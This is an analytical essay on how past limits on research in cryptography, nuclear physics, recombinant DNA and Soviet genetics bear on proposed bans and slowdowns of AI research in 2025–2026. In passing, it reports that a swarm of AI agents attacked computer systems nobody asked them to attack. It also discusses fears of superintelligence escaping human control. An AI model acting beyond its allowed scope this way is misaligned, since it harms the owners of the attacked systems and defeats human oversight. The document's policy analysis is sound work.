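The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had a near monopoly on cryptography until university researchers began publishing on it in the 1970s. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main American society of electrical engineers that such papers might violate arms export law. That October Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' results himself, because the university's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student. In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. After protests, it withdrew both orders within months of issuing them.

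From 1981, researchers could instead choose to show their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency asked for few changes, and authors were free to refuse them. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had already published the central discovery, public-key cryptography, in 1976. It lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, and banks and websites now depend on it.

Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the idea and the main methods of public-key cryptography. The agency kept them secret until 1997, and apparently nothing leaked. Outsiders still rediscovered the general idea after six years and the best-known method after four, so the secrecy delayed the rest of the world by no more than that. British companies gained no lead from the discovery.

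The US government restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000. Users evaded the rules easily because software is simple to copy. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread over the internet in 1991, and in 1995 his supporters exported its code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover. The controls still did some harm, because manufacturers complied by building weakened encryption into their products. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

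### Scientists who stopped themselves

Physicists have also kept their own work secret without any government asking them to. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues not to publish results on uranium fission, for fear that Germany would use them. Most American and British physicists were willing, but the attempt failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris kept publishing. A new effort succeeded in 1940. Quist records that a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed fission papers from that June and sent sensitive ones only to a few readers. Journals would later print these papers with their original dates, so authors did not lose credit for being first.

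Quist thinks that two of the withheld papers might have changed the German bomb project, one by showing that graphite would work well in a reactor and the other by explaining how to make plutonium. The German records make this less likely, since the army learned of its graphite error from Hanle and Weizsäcker found the plutonium route by himself. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

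By 1974, researchers had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, and some feared that an altered gut bacterium might spread a toxin or cancer genes. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Biologists paused these experiments, and no violations are known.

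In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which Paul Berg's 1974 letter had called for, with safety rules. The rules grew stricter with the estimated danger and included the use of weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made them conditions for its grants in June 1976 and relaxed them from the late 1970s, as no evidence of harm appeared. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake.

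The rules that followed hindered research more than the pause did. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard went to a military laboratory in England to try to copy the human insulin gene, because the rules required the highest level of containment. After returning, the group found that it had copied a rat gene by accident. Meanwhile Genentech, a young Californian company, had built the human gene from chemicals, which the rules did not restrict, and it announced human insulin that same month. The United States became the leader in biotechnology, so any delay must have been short.

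Berg's letter asked every country to join, but it could bind only scientists who cared about their standing with colleagues. Three months earlier, in April 1974, the Soviet leadership had ordered an expansion of molecular biology that contributed to Biopreparat, its secret weapons programme.

### Collections of technologies held back

Two projects have looked for restraint across many technologies. One, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied the three cases below in detail.

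| Technology | What people held back | Value forgone, by AI Impacts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | New power stations in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Human challenge trials | Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid-19 pandemic |

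The geoengineering figure overstates the temptation, because no single country would receive the trillions. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the net gain to a large country at about $10 billion a year. Climate scientists largely avoided publishing on the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued for studying it. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Environmental groups and official committees still blocked the two outdoor experiments researchers had attempted by March 2023. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor trials, so this restraint may be weakening.

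In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three cases and argues that limits on using a technology also slow its development. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition in the United States reduced construction from about 1970, leaving companies fewer chances to learn. Korzekwa also thinks that ethics boards delay trials partly because people blame them for approving a study that goes wrong but not for blocking one that would have saved lives. His main doubt is about who stood to gain, since a vaccine company, for example, would have captured little of the benefit of finishing two months sooner.

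The legal scholar Matthijs Maas covers a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He includes promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built for any reason, from weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft to a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. He says that only a few of these cases reflect real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. His list also includes the "Soviet internet", a planning network that ministries blocked to protect their own data and power, so it is weak evidence that anyone can deliberately give up a technology.

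Both collections consist of technologies that someone held back, which makes restraint look easier than it is. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then picked promising ones. Nobody can work out a success rate from such a list, because it leaves out failed attempts. Maas replies, in effect, that there is also a bias in the other direction, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and historians tend to assume they would never have worked. He is probably right that some restraint goes unnoticed, but neither he nor AI Impacts can say which bias is larger. His best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where the total number of programmes is roughly known. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered. Several of those states had an American promise of protection, however, and few other technologies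 come with a similar incentive for restraint.

### Why some limits held

Limits worked best when the research needed something that an authority could see and withhold. Nobody can build a power station unnoticed, and outdoor experiments in the upper atmosphere need permits. Stem cell researchers needed money, but the government was not the only source. Cryptographers needed little more than pencil, paper and a computer, so the NSA had almost nothing to withhold. Nuclear secrecy was an intermediate case, because governments could keep bomb material from most people but could not stop a writer from reading unclassified sources.

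Agreement among the researchers also mattered. The fission physicists and the biologists of 1974 feared the dangers the limits were meant to prevent, and there were at most a few hundred of them. They also kept credit for their work, in the physicists' case because their papers carried the original dates. Many stem cell scientists thought Bush's reasons were wrong and tried to get around his rules. Shared fear worked only among people who knew one another's work, which is why Berg's letter could not restrain Biopreparat.

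Secrecy could hide a finding but could not stop others from making it independently. Public-key cryptography, the plutonium route to the atomic bomb and the principle of the hydrogen bomb each had more than one discoverer. Where several groups were close to the same result, restricting one of them delayed it by a few years at most.

Short limits did the least lasting damage to the people who accepted them. Biologists who waited seven months in 1974 kept their students, equipment and plans. Small firms that lost control of their inventions for up to five years were still avoiding those subjects in the late 1950s. After its much harsher ban, Soviet genetics was short of young researchers. None of the milder limits stopped a whole country's specialists in a field from working for as long as the Soviet ban did, so we can't tell from them how a mild rule lasting a decade would affect training.

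## What the historical evidence implies for restrictions on AI research

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the draft, governments would ban some kinds of AI research and the largest training runs. A year later, AI companies had begun to slow parts of their own work, though by far less than the draft would require.

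### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. They fear that superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they regard even a 10 per cent chance of that as unacceptable. They admit that the political will for such a deal does not exist yet.

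The coalition would limit training, in which computers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites that inspectors can watch. People could keep using existing AI systems.

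Limits on training would soon become ineffective without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, an unmonitored run just below the monitoring threshold could match a run at today's ban threshold in a little over four years. A single invention can exceed this average rate. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

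The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and ways to make AI chips or design better ones. An international body would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Article VIII of an earlier version, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted all research on AI approaches beyond machine learning. The November draft covers other approaches only where they would lead towards superintelligence or undermine the checks.

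Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas, punish violations and collect reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Article IX* of the earlier version also had inspectors track researchers' whereabouts.

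Scher and colleagues think such checks are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They added up the contributors named for six leading models, got 2,708, and roughly doubled that to allow for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish enough detail. They think the people essential to the most advanced work number in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The estimate is believable for people who could build a leading model now, but less so for people who might find a cheaper way to build one given ten years.

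To support the articles restricting research, Scher and colleagues cite legal precedents such as the American "born secret" rule for nuclear data, secrecy orders on patents, export controls on cryptography and the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. These cases show that governments and scientists can restrict research, but they are weak support for a ban lasting decades. The court order against *The Progressive* held for about six months, and the biologists' moratorium lasted seven months. Scher and colleagues do not include Lysenko or Soviet cybernetics among their precedents, and the comparison between those cases and an AI ban is this report's inference from the history, not theirs.

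### Company and government steps in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation and lists voluntary measures by Anthropic.

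The best-known measure is a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work and will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this slowdown to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

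The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate the effect of the six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

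American officials have relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

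### How AI differs from the earlier fields

Leading AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for producing them. Past limits on research held best where an authority could see and withhold something the work required, so in this respect AI resembles nuclear power more than cryptography. This concentration of suppliers may not last, because China is developing its own supply chain.

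If a ban on AI research began now, knowledge of the field would survive better than Soviet genetics did under Stalin. AI researchers have published many of their methods, and anyone can download open models. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each took about four or five times as much computation to train as the draft agreement would allow. Soviet officials could destroy textbooks and stocks of mutant flies in 1948, but no government could recall every copy of a released model.

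AI also does some of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The draft agreement allows people to keep using existing models because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is now weaker, so inspectors would have to watch what people use the models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting new training. Counting skilled people also matters less if a company can run thousands of copies of a skilled model.

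The same change would make it easier to restart the field. Soviet genetics could not recover until people who had trained before the war taught a new generation, but a model that can do research can be stored on a disk for decades without losing any of its knowledge.

Governments already know that AI has military uses, whereas Stalin gave up genetics when his officials saw no military use for it. Under the draft agreement, military and intelligence data centres could have lighter checks than commercial ones, though inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody there was doing dangerous work. If those checks were weak, the result might resemble Soviet computing in the 1950s, which served hardly anyone but weapons designers.

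### A country that restricts alone loses its lead

Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues, who want a long halt, broadly agree with that figure and think a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months. Amodei's argument also assumes that a restriction slows the country that adopts it, that its rivals keep their pace, and that falling behind does that country lasting harm.

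Restrictions do not always slow a country for long. American stem cell scientists recovered with private money while President Bush's funding rules were still in force. A legal limit on AI training would be harder to get around than a funding rule, because donors could not legally fund training beyond the limit.

The weakest assumption is that rivals would keep advancing at the same pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese would have less capable models whose output they could train on ("distillation") and worse algorithms to steal. History suggests that followers do depend on leaders. Soviet engineers could not copy IBM's System/360 before IBM had designed it, and American biochemists published less once the First World War had cut them off from German research.

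Nobody has measured how much losing access to new American models would slow a rival. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and stops completely. A rival that keeps its full pace would catch up in nine months, and one slowed by a third would take thirteen and a half. After that, the rival would have nothing left to copy and would lead the field. This effect is therefore a better argument for slowing down than for stopping unilaterally.

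The effects of falling behind have varied. The Soviet Union lost its lead in human genetics after 1937, but the state had shot or imprisoned the field's leading people. The United States became the leader in biotechnology despite its recombinant DNA rules, because its biologists kept their laboratories and students. Amodei instead worries about what a rival could do with powerful AI while it was ahead. No historical case tests that, though the race for the atomic bomb shows that governments take such a possibility seriously.

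Some supporters of a pause accept much of this argument. Lifland wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal, and, if negotiations fail, to resume as slowly as they safely can. But rivals can see restraint as a sign of secret work, as the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov rightly did when American journals stopped printing papers on fission. An announced pause with inspectors would be a clearer signal than silence, but Chinese officials might still suspect secret work.

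The argument is sound for restrictions that last longer than the lead, unless rivals join the restrictions or depend heavily on the leader's work. It is weak against a six-week delay.

### Banned research goes underground or abroad

Scientists have often taken their work abroad. The chemists who fled Nazi Germany raised American patenting in their fields, and exiles who left early helped colleagues follow. If one rich country stayed outside an AI agreement, it could probably attract a capable group, since few people are essential to the most advanced work. Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions against states that refuse to join, and would allow cyber or military attacks on superintelligence projects as a last resort. A national ban would provide none of these tools against foreign employers.

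Continuing research underground worked less well. The few geneticists who kept working under Lysenko preserved their knowledge, but the major advances of those years came from abroad, and most of their colleagues recanted, retrained or left science. This supports the view of Scher and colleagues that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". Scher and colleagues also recommend paying people to stay away from restricted work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

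A small secret group with only a few chips would be very slow to train a leading model. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them working at half speed would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Finding a better algorithm may take much less computation. Scher and colleagues concede that an effort on an alternative kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that intelligence services could miss it. Cryptography had the same problem, because outsiders needed little equipment to rediscover the public-key method that British intelligence was keeping secret. Whether a ban on research into AI algorithms would work therefore depends on whether researchers can tell that an idea works before testing it on thousands of chips.

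Biopreparat is the more worrying precedent. This secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people despite the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and outsiders know about it largely through two officials who left for the West. Scher and colleagues, however, expect determined intelligence services to notice any large AI effort.

The draft has stronger checks than the 1972 treaty, which provided for no routine inspections. Inspectors would watch chip factories and data centres continuously, and whistleblowers could get asylum and money. But a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites.

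### A ban can buy years

The AI Futures Project has published a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The measures that companies have adopted or proposed would delay it by much less.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
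| The same 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

*An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of improvements made by AI to AI. All the estimates are uncertain.*

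*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results do not independently confirm Lifland's. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods cause little delay because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Genentech similarly got around the recombinant DNA rules by building the human insulin gene from chemicals.

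A limit on computing power is harder to get around. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that auditors check how companies use their computers and that capabilities research get a smaller share of computing power. In one example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and most of the freed capacity goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean would start in January 2027 and use the year gained to work out a more lasting arrangement.

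The largest delays in the historical record came from much harsher measures than those proposed for AI research. The ban on genetics delayed Soviet biology by an estimated 10 to 25 years, but the best biochemical laboratories had nearly caught up by about 1980 because they could read what foreign scientists had found in the meantime. If every capable country stopped AI research, nobody could catch up that way, and a ten-year halt might delay the whole world by ten years.

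The delay from a halt could be shorter if companies accumulated chips during it and then trained much larger models as soon as it ended. The draft agreement lets the Executive Council cap chip production, partly to prevent a state from building up capacity and then breaking the agreement. Permitted research might also shorten the delay by producing ideas that speed up later progress, as work on skin cells gave stem cell scientists a way to avoid using embryos.

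A ban also has to last. Soviet geneticists got laboratories back before Lysenko fell because physicists pointed to the danger of radiation. Generals and companies would have stronger arguments for resuming AI research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, though the other members could act during that time to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. It is doubtful that they could stop the United States or China.

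People who want extra time also disagree about how much would be useful. Amodei believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and would probably require a deal with China. A cap on computing might by itself provide the time Amodei has in mind, but only an international ban could provide as much as Lifland thinks necessary. The longest such restraints on record cover activities that are easy to detect, such as building power stations or testing geoengineering outdoors.

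### Bans on false grounds are the wrong comparison

Stalin banned genetics in favour of Lysenko's false theory. People who want to restrict AI research could argue that the resulting delay to Soviet genetics does not count against them, because they fear that AI research will succeed and want to delay it. Scher and colleagues do not discuss Lysenko, but their reasoning suggests this argument. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend a ban on AI research because they see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

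A ban on AI research would differ from Lysenkoism in one important way. It would not create a rival group of scientists with jobs to protect, who would teach students that neural networks do not work. The inspectors and officials who enforced the ban might also be slow to give up their powers, however.

The Soviet ban on genetics shows that a police state can cripple a science inside its borders, but it is poor evidence that governments can stop the development of something they badly want. The ban held back medical genetics and agricultural teaching the longest, while the state built up genetic engineering for weapons. AI restrictions are meant to do the reverse, delaying the most powerful systems while protecting medicine and other useful applications. To achieve that, governments would have to bind their own armed forces, and neither Stalin nor Hitler gave up a field that he expected to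 win him a war.

The methods of a ban also do damage, whatever the reasons for it. The German departments that lost scientists in the 1930s stayed weaker for decades. Under the draft agreement, countries could not teach banned research. Scher and colleagues want AI development to resume one day under international control, but after 20 years many of today's experts would have retired and few younger people would have learned the work. The damage would probably be smaller than in Soviet genetics, because engineers would still build narrow AI systems and existing models would preserve some of the skill.

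The ban would also restrict useful research. More efficient chips save electricity for data centre users, but Scher and colleagues would restrict research on them because efficient chips are easier to hide. A better training method can improve medical AI as well as general-purpose AI. Officials would have to decide such cases one by one, and the international body could revise the boundary as the science changed. The Soviet ban aimed at geneticists also harmed physiologists and anthropologists, though Soviet officials did not care where the boundary lay.

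Restricting AI research can also hold back safety work, and this objection applies to AI more than to any of the earlier fields. Some of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable, and safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. He compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The biologists who drew up the recombinant DNA rules avoided this problem by allowing most experiments under containment. A complete ban would have kept them from learning that their fears were exaggerated.

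The draft makes some allowance for this. The coalition's technical body could test new models securely and authorise special training runs for safety research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, though a separate limit on post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, would restrict some experiments. Scher and colleagues doubt that more capable AI would help enough with alignment, because the systems best able to solve it would also be the most dangerous if misaligned.

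Amodei himself calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well. If he is right, a halt now would set safety research back much less than one in 2023 would have, which weakens one of the main arguments against stopping.
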